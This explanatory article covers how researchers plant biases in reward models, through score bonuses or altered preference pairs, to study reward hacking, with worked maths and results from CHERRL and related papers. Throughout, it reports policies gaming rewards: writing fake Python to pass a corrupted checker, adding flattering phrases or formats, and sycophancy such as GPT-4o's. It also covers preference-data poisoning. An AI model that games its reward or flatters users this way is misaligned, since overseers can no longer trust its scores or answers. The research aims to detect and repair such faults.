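# Planting known biases in reward models to study reward hacking

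## What is a planted bias in a reward model, and why would anyone plant one?

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five strong reward models and found that they were still biased towards length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), despite earlier work on these biases. These are natural biases, which are unwanted preferences that a reward model acquired without anyone intending it. A planted bias is a similar fault that researchers add to the score on purpose, such as an extra half point for any answer with a bullet list. Because the researchers chose the fault, they know which feature the score overrates and can watch what a language model does when it trains on that score.

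### From preference pairs to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, splits the standard method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. Researchers call the language model in this step the policy, meaning a rule that produces responses to prompts.

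The preference data come in pairs. A labeller reads a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and marks the better one. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score r and that the scores fix the chance of winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

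A response's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, a response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88% of the time.

Developers usually make the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the response to prompt x that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost. The loss is large when the loser outscores the winner. The formula has no term for quality, so any feature that is more common in winners than in losers will tend to raise the score, whether it is a correct derivation or a cheerful opening.

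*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "reward model" more broadly to include language models that developers prompt to grade responses. Such a model is commonly called a judge, and it often uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Researchers have planted biases both in judges and in reward models in the narrower sense.

### From a score to a policy

The last step has a standard objective, which Chaoqi Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, write as

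$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π_θ is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from that start, and the weight β sets the price of drift. The policy that does best under this objective has a known form:

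$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e^{1/β}, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so a small β means strong optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on this formula but uses β for the inverse quantity. The formula describes the optimum, which real training only approximates.

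The r in the objective is the proxy reward, the score the policy trains on. The true reward is the quality the designers want in the response, whether or not anyone can measure it. The two often rise together early in training. Later, the policy may start reward hacking, which means it finds responses that score well without being good, so the proxy reward keeps climbing while the true reward levels off or falls.

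Lambert discusses reward hacking as over-optimisation and distinguishes it from overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, by the same measure. A policy that hacks its reward improves on the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong measure. As an example of where this can lead, Lambert cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Preference data that overweights supportive answers can reinforce such behaviour.

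Researchers can only see the two curves diverge if they can compute the true reward, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated a large reward model's score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained other, mostly much smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score is an example of a reference reward, which is the score an experiment treats as the true reward, whether or not that is justified.

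### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Every proxy contains errors, and the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Random errors average out as the number of labels grows. Suppose labellers choose between two equally good responses, one long and one short, by tossing a coin. With ten labels, the split is 7 to 3 or more lopsided about a third of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns a 7 to 3 split into a false lead of 0.85 points. With ten thousand labels, each response gets between 49% and 51% of the votes about 19 times out of 20, which gives a false lead of at most 0.04 points.

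If labellers lean slightly towards length and choose the long response 60% of the time, a reward model trained on enough of their labels will score it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher. More data only make the estimate of this error more precise. Optimisation then enlarges the error's effect. If the starting model writes the long version half the time, the optimal policy writes it 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the odds are (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or 58 to 1, so the policy writes the long version 98% of the time, even though the responses are no better.

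Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for sycophancy, assuming unlimited data, a reward function that can take any shape, and labellers who fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, the learned reward favours agreeing with a user's false belief exactly when the labellers' average log-odds favour it, across pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects the user. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues class spurious correlations in the labels as irreducible error, which neither more data nor a larger model removes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same reasoning to labellers who work under stress. Effects that vary independently around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction remains, even if the labellers never influence one another. It is still a hypothesis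 that stress shifts real preference labels this way.

The cleanest experiments comparing random and systematic reward errors use arithmetic, where a program can check the answer and the true reward is known. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on other features of the question or response, such as a keyword. They trained two open models on sums of long decimals and deliberately corrupted the checker. Randomly flipping its verdicts mostly just slowed learning. When the checker instead passed every response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and report an arbitrary result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with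 a correct checker.

A policy can't learn to exploit random error, because the error rate stays the same whatever the policy writes. A systematic error has a trigger, and the error rate climbs as the policy learns to produce that trigger. When Egashira and colleagues' checker accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from a modest level to almost all by about step 50. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to what training will do.

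The error also has to give undeserved reward, because that is the kind of systematic error a policy can exploit. Systematic errors that withhold reward mostly slow training, since the policy can learn to avoid them. In another run, the checker rejected correct answers written in English, and one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Random errors in the reward can also hurt training. Gupta and Joshi report a run with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, so the share of right rewards exceeded the share of wrong ones by only 20 percentage points. The policy still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

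Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy scores then partly selects responses whose noise happens to be high, and the share of any proxy gain that reflects a higher gold reward is Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, that share is half. The gold score should therefore climb more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so either the noise was not normally distributed or some of the error was not independent noise.

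### Writing the error down

Gao and colleagues knew their reference reward, but they did not choose the errors in their proxies. Those were whatever the smaller models happened to get wrong. Ordinary training runs are worse still. Xuekang Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, name three obstacles to learning anything from them:

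- Nobody can observe the true quality of a response, so a rising score may mean better answers or better exploitation.
- A judge has many biases at once, tangled together, so researchers can rarely trace a behaviour to one of them.
- Nobody knows at which step the hacking began, which leaves no fixed point for studying its causes or for testing an alarm.

They model an ordinary judge's score as the true reward, plus a joint term B for all of its biases, plus noise. Reward hacking is then the situation in which the average of B rises during training while the average true reward stalls or falls. Unfortunately only the sum is visible. Their environment, CHERRL, replaces it with a sum whose parts are visible, one from an ordinary judge and one from a judge that looks only for the planted feature. In the notation used here,

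$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) = r_{\text{reference}}(x,y) + c \cdot b(x,y)$$

where b is 1 if the response has the planted feature and 0 if it does not, and c is the bonus size.

Suppose the bonus c is 0.5. Early in training, 4% of responses have the feature and the average proxy reward is 0.57. Later, 80% have it and the average is 0.90. In an ordinary run, an observer would see only this rise, which looks like success. Here we can subtract the bonus, which contributes 0.02 to the early average and 0.40 to the later one, and see that the reference reward fell from 0.55 to 0.50. This reveals a change in quality only to the extent that the reference reward can be trusted, so Xuekang Wang and colleagues call theirs an "operational reference for task quality".

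The judge's own biases remain in the reference reward with or without the bonus. Researchers can therefore isolate the effect of the bonus by training once with it and once without it, changing nothing else. If a habit appears only in the run with the bonus, then, barring chance, the bonus caused it.

Planting a bias lets researchers measure when hacking starts. At each training step, Xuekang Wang and colleagues record the gap between proxy and reference reward, and the share of high-scoring responses that show the feature that the planted bias rewards. They count hacking as starting at the first step where both measures exceed set thresholds. Because any one choice of thresholds is arbitrary, they try twelve pairs, use the most common result, and report the spread. In the six runs where hacking appeared, it started between step 68 and step 478.

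The equation is exact only when researchers add the bonus directly to the score. They can also plant a bias by altering the pairs a reward model trains on, but then they have to measure how large a preference the model picked up.

Researchers use such experiments to watch hacking unfold and to compare how soon a policy finds different biases. They also use them to test repairs. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred response in 80% of their altered pairs and in front of the rejected one in the other 20%, then tried to train a reward model that would ignore the phrase. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a test of a different repair with the same phrase. When researchers know when hacking began, they can also check the results of detectors, programs that search training logs for signs of hacking.

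The results matter outside the laboratory only if natural biases behave in the same way, and they may not. The planted bias rewards a fixed string, "Yes, you are right." Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models prompts in which a user pushes a wrong answer, and on roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the user. This bias appears on only some prompts, and no single phrase marks it. It is unclear whether a policy would find and exploit such a bias as it does a half-point bonus for a fixed phrase, or whether a repair that makes a reward model ignore the phrase would also reduce the natural bias.

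## How is a bias added directly to the score?

The simplest way to plant a bias is to leave the reward model or judge unchanged and alter its score before the policy receives it. A second program checks each response for the chosen feature and adds a bonus to the score if the feature is present. Researchers don't have to retrain a reward model, and they can make the bias stronger or weaker by changing the size of the bonus.

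### CHERRL's two judges

In CHERRL, Xuekang Wang and colleagues use the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, for both judges. The first judge scores each response from 0 to 1 against the task's rubric, and this score is the reference reward. The second checks for the planted feature and outputs 1 or 0, which determines whether the response earns the bonus.

In the main runs, c is 0.5, so a mediocre response with a reference score of 0.5 that has the feature ties with a perfect response that lacks it.

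The policy is a small model, Qwen3-4B. It trains either on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, or on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that experts wrote and reviewed. Each run uses one dataset and plants one of four biases, which makes eight runs.

| Bias | What earns the bonus | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Specific words | Words related to "empower" (VerInstruct); a closing line with "feel free" (HealthBench) |
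| Format | A fixed layout | Exactly three section headers, or another explicit three-part structure (VerInstruct) |
| Tone | Blessing phrases | A polite or reassuring closing line (HealthBench) |
| Self-praise | Praise of the response itself | A closing note claiming that the answer meets the user's need (HealthBench) |

Following earlier work on judges, Xuekang Wang and colleagues classify the lexical and format biases as semantically irrelevant, and the tone and self-praise biases as semantically relevant. The two classes can be hard to tell apart. On HealthBench, a response that ends "Feel free to ask if you are still worried" could plausibly earn either the lexical or the tone bonus. The lexical feature also differs between the two task sets, so any difference between the two lexical runs could be due to the words rather than the task.

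### Adding to one copy and subtracting from the other

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Atticus Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a simpler method, with no second judge. It adds a bias to the score when pattern matching finds one of three features: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, or a bulleted or numbered list. The paper uses the biased scores to test an automated search for features that a reward model scores highly and a judge scores poorly. It does not train a policy on the scores.

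This test uses two copies of the same reward model. When a response has the feature, one copy adds c to its score and the other subtracts c. Because both copies start from the same original score, their final scores differ by 2c on responses with the feature and are equal on all others.

The planted feature would be too easy to find if it were the only difference between the two scores, so Atticus Wang and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to both. The noise stands for every other attribute on which a real reward model and a real judge might disagree. Real disagreements would make the search harder than this noise does, because they depend on the text and some would correlate with the planted feature. For example, responses with lists may also be longer, so a search could confuse a preference for lists with a preference for length. Independent noise makes the feature harder to detect, but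 it doesn't create this kind of confusion.

### What a bonus does to a ranking

CHERRL trains its policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares a group of responses to the same prompt. Standard GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a policy writes four responses to one prompt, and two of them have the planted feature.

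| Response | Feature | Reference score | Proxy reward (c = 0.5) | Advantage from reference | Advantage from proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.80 | 0.80 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
| B | no | 0.70 | 0.70 | +0.70 | −1.07 |
| C | yes | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.46 | +1.60 |
| D | yes | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.39 | −0.53 |

The reference score ranks the responses A, B, C, D, and the proxy ranks them C, A, D, B. Training now reinforces C the most, even though it is a below-average response. It most strongly discourages B, the second-best response. It also discourages D, which has the feature, because the bonus wasn't enough to raise D's score to the group's average.

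Adding the bonus c swaps the order of two responses when the one with the feature originally scored below the one without it by less than c. Here, three of the four pairs in which only one response has the feature swap, and the exception is A, which stays ahead of D. With c = 0.3 only B and C would swap, and with c = 1.0 all four pairs would. The bonus never changes the order of two responses that both have the feature or both lack it.

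The effect of a bonus therefore depends on how far apart the reference scores are. If the same four responses had scores of 8.0, 7.0, 4.5 and 2.5 on a ten-point scale, a bonus of 0.5 would not change the ranking. If their scores were 0.80, 0.79, 0.76 and 0.74, a bonus of 0.07 would rank both responses with the feature above the other two.

In the extreme case, all the reference scores in a group are equal. If one response in four has the feature, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether c is 0.5 or 0.005, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up any remaining difference. *EFRame* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, describes this problem for rewards that combine accuracy with secondary terms such as length. When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, the secondary term decides the advantages, and training may reward a wrong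 answer for being short. For this reason, the paper's experiments use yes-or-no rewards where possible.

If all of the responses in a group have the feature, or none do, the bonus cancels out of the advantages. A policy that never writes a blessing phrase therefore gets no training signal that the phrase would raise its score.

### How large is a bonus of 0.5?

The effect of c depends on the scale of the scores and the strength of optimisation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant, with the KL penalty β fixed, has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by that constant. A bonus of c = 0.5 makes a response 148 times as likely, relative to the others, if β is 0.1, but only 1.6 times as likely if β is 1.

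Adding 0.5 to the score is a shift of half the reference score's range in CHERRL, but a modest one on the scale of Skywork-V2-8B, a widely used reward model. When Atticus Wang and colleagues gave Skywork-V2-8B prompts about made-up events, adding specific false details to a response raised its score by 2.52 points on average.

Xuekang Wang and colleagues repeated two of their settings with different bonus sizes:

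| Bonus size (c) | Onset, "feel free" phrase on HealthBench | Onset, fixed format on VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | step 133 | step 316 |
| 0.5 | step 91 | step 301 |
| 1.0 | step 70 | step 262 |

More than tripling the bonus roughly halved the time to onset in one setting and shortened it by about a sixth in the other. Part of this may come from how onset is measured. One of the two conditions for onset is that the average gap between proxy and reference reward reaches a threshold between 0.08 and 0.12. That gap is the bonus, c, times the share of responses that earn it. To reach 0.10, a third of responses must earn the bonus at c = 0.3, but only a tenth at c = 1.0. Unless the thresholds change with c, a larger bonus makes the measured onset earlier even if the policy behaves the same way.

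The other condition has a similar problem. It depends on how common the feature is among responses with a proxy reward of at least 0.99. At c = 1.0, the bonus alone is enough to put a response in this group, while at c = 0.3 the response also needs a reference score of at least 0.69. A larger bonus probably does speed up discovery, since it changes more rankings, but these step counts may overstate the effect.

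After onset, the bonus size seems to matter less. In the format setting, the feature took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses at all three sizes. Xuekang Wang and colleagues conclude that the speed of this stage hardly depends on c. The phrase setting supports this less clearly, since the spread from 20% to 60% took 29 steps at c = 0.3, and 18 and 20 steps at the larger sizes. GRPO itself would make the effect of bonus size level off somewhat, because once the bonus is much larger than the differences in reference score, dividing by the standard deviation cancels any further increase.

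### Yes-or-no and graded features

A yes-or-no bonus adds nothing to the score for a partial version of the feature, so the policy has to produce the complete feature at least once before training can reinforce it. A reward or penalty for length, however, affects the policy from the first step, because responses to the same prompt almost always differ in length.

Lamparth and colleagues train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the score from Skywork-V2-8B minus a length penalty of c points per 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They set c to 0, 4 or 8 and run four random seeds at each setting, with the c = 0 runs as the control. They intend the penalty to correct a natural bias toward longer responses, but they build it the same way as a planted bias, subtracting points instead of adding them. The penalty is severe enough that, at c = 4, cutting 63 tokens raises a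 response's score by as much as the false details that Atticus Wang and colleagues tested would raise it on average.

A graded reward also has no natural stopping point. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports experiments that rewarded a policy for longer responses and for words that mark steps of reasoning, to encourage more thorough reasoning. In an earlier evaluation, however, correct responses had been much shorter on average than incorrect ones. The researchers capped the keyword reward at 20 so that the model would not learn to produce only keywords, but they still found that models could exploit rewards that favour length.

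A planted feature is often a matter of degree, even when the bonus is all or nothing. Five of CHERRL's authors independently rated the feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses. All five agreed on 85, and in 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one grade. A judge that must answer 0 or 1 has to set a threshold for how strong the feature must be, and that threshold affects how soon the policy earns its first bonus.

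A middle option is a score with a few fixed levels. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on prompts that contain a wrong answer. The reward was +1 for agreeing with that answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Before training, the model had corrected the wrong answer in two of three sampled prompts. The reward for hedging gives such a model an intermediate step towards agreement, because a hedged response scores higher than a contradiction even when no response in the group agrees outright.

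### One bias, several, or none with a name

Sahoo also added up to 0.5 points for words that express certainty. The full reward contains two biases, one for agreement and one for certainty, and no reference score, so it doesn't favour correct answers. Only the KL penalty and the model's existing behaviour limit how far the policy moves toward these biases. This design is suitable for making a model sycophantic on purpose, but it can't show a policy trading quality for a bonus, because the reward never included quality. If the trained model is overconfident, either bias or both could be the cause.

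CHERRL plants one bias per run. Its formula would allow several, with a separate c for each, but the number of runs needed would grow quickly. To separate the effects of two biases from their interaction, researchers need four runs: one with neither bias, one with each alone and one with both. Testing every combination of four biases would take sixteen runs. In their tests of detectors, Xuekang Wang and colleagues leave combined biases to later work.

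Researchers can distort the score itself, without tying the error to a feature of the text. In a synthetic experiment, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets the proxy reward equal to the true reward except at the extreme high end of the proxy's scores, which it distorts. This lets the researchers control the amount of error, but a reader can't recognise the hacking from the responses because there is no phrase or layout to look for.

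### When the feature detector makes mistakes

A pattern matcher takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. It works well for features with a fixed form, such as an opening "Certainly", but poorly for features that depend on meaning. Sahoo used keyword lists to recognise agreement, and a list containing "yes" could wrongly count "Yes, many people believe that, but it is wrong" as agreement. Layouts can also be hard to match. CHERRL's pattern for a three-part structure has to exclude plain three-item lists, because ordinary answers contain them too.

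A language model can recognise self-praise in many wordings, but its mistakes are harder to predict. If those mistakes are random, they mainly weaken the planted bias. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) models a yes-or-no reward that random errors sometimes flip, and the same arithmetic applies to a bonus c. If the detector wrongly finds the feature in a share f of the responses without it and misses it in a share m of those with it, the feature raises the score by c(1 − f − m) on average. With c = 0.5, f = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the effective bonus is 0.35.

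If the second judge makes systematic mistakes, the planted bias becomes a different one. For example, if the judge accepts any closing summary as self-praise, the policy may learn to write summaries. The log still separates the reference reward from the bonus correctly, but the label "self-praise" is wrong. CHERRL has a partial safeguard because it uses separate pattern matchers, rather than the second judge, to measure how common the feature is. If a policy earned the bonus with text outside the patterns, the gap between proxy and reference reward would grow with no recorded onset.

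One of CHERRL's experiments gives a rough check on the second judge. Xuekang Wang and colleagues explicitly asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, 300 times per bias. The judge accepted 100% of the responses for the lexical bias, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. It can therefore have missed the feature in at most 5% of the self-praise responses. They attribute the format figure to a small model's difficulty with the layout, but a judge that was too strict about layout would produce the same number.

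## How is a bias planted through the training data?

Researchers can also plant a bias in the preference pairs that a reward model learns from. They alter some of the pairs so that a chosen feature appears more often in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then train the reward model as usual. The bias is then part of the reward model, as natural biases are, rather than a bonus added by a separate program. The drawback is that researchers can't set the bonus size c directly. They choose the fraction of all pairs to alter (the contamination share) and how often the feature appears in the preferred response of an altered pair (the placement rate p), but c depends on what the reward model learns from those pairs.

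### A phrase in front of the answer

Several of these experiments use the phrase "Yes, you are right." Chaoqi Wang and colleagues, whose 80/20 split corresponds to p = 0.8, used a small set of 1,727 examples. In each prompt, the user asks a question, suggests an answer and admits to being unsure. The suggested answer is always correct, so these pairs can teach the reward model to favor the phrase, but not to prefer a false answer that pleases the user.

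The policy also learns to use the phrase by imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on the preferred responses, most of which now open with the phrase.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues) adds the same phrase to a larger public dataset, HelpSteer3. It alters 20, 40 or 80% of the pairs and sets p to 30, 50 or 70%, for nine combinations. Its standard example alters 40% of the pairs with a 70/30 placement. *RRM* (2024), a paper on a repair for reward models, uses a more extreme version. It puts "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred responses and none of the rejected ones, so p is 1.

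### What an ideal reward model learns

Bayes' rule gives the bonus that a perfect learner would acquire. Suppose that labellers compared responses A and B before anyone inserted the phrase, and that the log-odds of A winning are s = r(A) − r(B), as in the Bradley-Terry model. An experimenter now puts the phrase in the winner with probability p and otherwise in the loser, paying attention to nothing but the label. Finding the phrase in A is then evidence about which response won:

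$$\frac{P(A\text{ wins}\mid\text{phrase in }A)}{P(B\text{ wins}\mid\text{phrase in }A)} = \frac{P(A\text{ wins})}{P(B\text{ wins})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{phrase in }A\mid A\text{ wins})}{P(\text{phrase in }A\mid B\text{ wins})} = e^{s}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Taking logarithms gives s + ln(p/(1 − p)), so a reward model that fits the altered data perfectly gives A its old score plus

$$c = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

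The bonus is 1.39 at p = 0.8 and 0.85 at p = 0.7. It is zero at p = 0.5, because the phrase carries no information about the label, and becomes a penalty of 0.85 at p = 0.3. If two responses are otherwise equal, the one with the phrase wins with probability p, by the same arithmetic as for the labellers who chose the longer response 60% of the time. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by (p/(1 − p))^{1/β}. At β = 0.1, that factor is about a million for p = 0.8 and about 4,800 for p = 0.7.

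The contamination share does not appear in the formula. Pairs without the phrase carry no information about c, so altering 20% or 80% of the data should produce the same c, although a larger share makes it easier to learn. If the phrase were the only cue to the label, 100 altered pairs at p = 0.8 would typically be enough to estimate c to within about 0.5, and 10,000 pairs to within about 0.05.

This independence from the share holds only if the feature is absent from the rest of the data. Suppose that 500 planted pairs have bold text in the preferred response, and that another 500 ordinary pairs have bold text in only one response, split evenly between winners and losers. The winner then has the bold text in 750 of the 1,000 pairs, so the ideal c is ln 3, or 1.10. With 1,500 ordinary pairs instead of 500, c would drop to 0.51. This dilution is negligible for a phrase that hardly anyone writes,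 but not for common features such as length.

At p = 1, every response with the phrase wins, so the loss keeps falling as c rises and no finite bonus is ideal. The gradient shrinks as c grows, however. For two otherwise equal responses, its size is 1/(1 + e^c), which is 0.5 when c is 0, 0.12 when c is 2 and 0.02 when c is 4. Under plain gradient descent, c grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The bonus that the *RRM* recipe plants therefore depends on the length of training, the learning rate and any penalty on large weights, so another laboratory could get a different bonus from the same data.

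Small differences in procedure can also change the ideal bonus. Chaoqi Wang and colleagues' description also fits adding the phrase to each response independently, with an 80% chance for preferred responses and a 20% chance for rejected ones. Then 64% of pairs have the phrase only in the preferred response, 4% have it only in the rejected one, and the rest have it in both or neither. The ratio is 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so the ideal bonus doubles to 2.77.

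### Where real training departs from the ideal

The nine combinations in Li and colleagues' study allow a rough test of the formula. Li and colleagues measured how often an ordinary reward model picks the preferred response, first on normal test pairs and then on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected response. Accuracy should be lower on the second set if the model has learned a bonus for the phrase, and higher if it has learned a penalty.

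| Placement rate (p) | Ideal bonus (c) | 20% of pairs altered | 40% altered | 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | 85.5 → 91.0 | 86.0 → 88.9 | 82.3 → 90.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 85.7 → 84.9 | 87.0 → 84.8 | 86.3 → 85.3 |
| 70% | +0.85 | 85.2 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 82.6 | 86.4 → 79.7 |

(Accuracy in %, on normal pairs → on pairs with the phrase in the rejected response.)

The measured effects have the predicted signs, but their sizes match the prediction less well. At p = 70%, the phrase lowers accuracy by about 2 points when Li and colleagues alter 20 or 40% of the pairs, and by 6.7 points when they alter 80%. The ideal formula predicts no such difference, so training at the lower shares probably stopped before the model learned the full bonus. At p = 50%, where the ideal bonus is zero, the phrase still lowers accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points. In the standard setting, with 40% of pairs altered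 and a 70/30 placement, the drop is 1.8 points, no more than in the 50/50 control. On this measure, it's hard to tell whether that recipe planted much of a bias.

Some of the scatter may come from the test. The overall accuracies that Li and colleagues report are close to averages of the two columns weighted by the contamination share, which suggests that the two accuracies come from different test pairs rather than from the same pairs with and without the phrase. Accuracy also changes only when the bonus reverses a comparison, and a bonus of 0.85 reverses only the closer ones. Scoring each response with and without the phrase and averaging the difference would estimate c directly.

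The derivation assumes that placement depends only on the label. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, used a variant in which placement also depends on the prompt. When the user's opinion was correct, they put "Yes, you are right." in the preferred response 80% of the time. When the opinion was wrong, they put the phrase in the rejected response 20% of the time. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the phrase appears in the preferred response in 80% of altered pairs, as before.

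However, the ideal reward model for these data is not sycophantic. The phrase always marks the winner when the user is right and the loser when the user is wrong, so a model that can tell the two cases apart will reward the phrase in the first case and penalize it in the second. Only a model that can't tell them apart learns a flat bonus of 1.39. Ng and colleagues' ordinary reward model, a small network reading the output of an older language model called BERT, seems to have been unable to tell them apart. When they varied the placement at test time, its accuracy fell as low as 47%, about what random scores achieved. A stronger reward model trained on the same pairs could be much less biased.

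Another assumption is that the labels stay partly random even when the quality of both responses is known. This fails for questions with a right answer. If a reward model can recognise that answer, it can predict every label without the phrase, and the loss no longer determines c. The model's reliance on each cue then depends on which one training picks up more easily. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tests competing planted cues. In one task, the useful cue was whether the start of a text contained an even number of spaces, and the misleading cue was a hyphen at the front. Another task swapped their roles. Training favoured cues that were easier to extract. Those tests concern the reinforcement learning step rather than the fitting of a reward model, but a fixed opening phrase is about as easy to extract as any cue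 in text, so reward models may well rely on it more than the formula implies.

### A few hundred pairs of bold text

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted formatting biases with far fewer altered pairs. They began with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses that GPT-4 had graded, and deleted those that contained the format in question. To make the planted pairs, they collected responses with bold text or lists, stripped the formatting from a copy of each, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. The two responses in a planted pair therefore differ only in format, and p is 1.

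Reward models were trained from Llama-3-8B on the mixture and tested on 200 counterfactual pairs for each format. The two versions in each pair again differed only in formatting, so an unbiased model should prefer the formatted one about half the time.

| Planted pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
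| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

(Each row adds pairs for one format only.)

Whether lists or bold text is easier to plant depends on the dose. The smallest dose, roughly 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20.5 points and the preference for bold text by 3.5. Bold text moved ahead at a dose of 0.70%, which is about 500 pairs at most. Zhang and colleagues observed that bold text tends to dominate when they plant both formats in equal amounts, so their combined run used twice as many list pairs as bold pairs. The resulting model preferred bold text in 83% of pairs and lists in 80%.

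The smaller differences could be due to chance. With 200 test pairs, a change of 3.5 points is seven pairs. In a separate comparison of repairs, Zhang and colleagues trained another model after deleting pairs with formatted responses, and it preferred bold text 49% of the time, against 57.5% for the baseline here. Their evidence that a preference for bold text survives the removal of every bold example is therefore weak. The jumps to 88% for bold text and 71.5% for lists are much too large to be due to chance.

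These percentages also show that the effect of the planted bias varies between responses. If the reward model added the same bonus c to every response with bold text, the formatted version would win all 200 comparisons, however small c was, because nothing else differs within a pair. A win rate of 88% means that formatting lowered the score or left it unchanged for some responses. The equation with a constant c is therefore only an approximation of a learned bias.

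Less than 1% of the data was enough for a clear effect here, while Li and colleagues' phrase had a clear harmful effect at p = 70% only after they altered 80% of the pairs. One reason is that the planted format pairs teach the bias much more directly. The two texts in each pair are identical except for format, so a reward model can lower its loss on them only by learning the format, whereas a pair with an inserted phrase also contains a difference in quality. Zhang and colleagues also placed the format with perfect consistency and removed the ordinary pairs that might have contradicted it. Their test is more sensitive too, because any positive bonus for the format decides a comparison between otherwise identical texts, while the phrase has to overcome a real gap in quality.

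### Relabelling and filtering

Besides adding or removing text, researchers can plant a bias by changing only the labels. This suits features that ordinary responses already have, such as length. The early work of this kind comes from security researchers, who treat planting a bias as an attack (data poisoning) and study how much harm a dishonest labeller could do.

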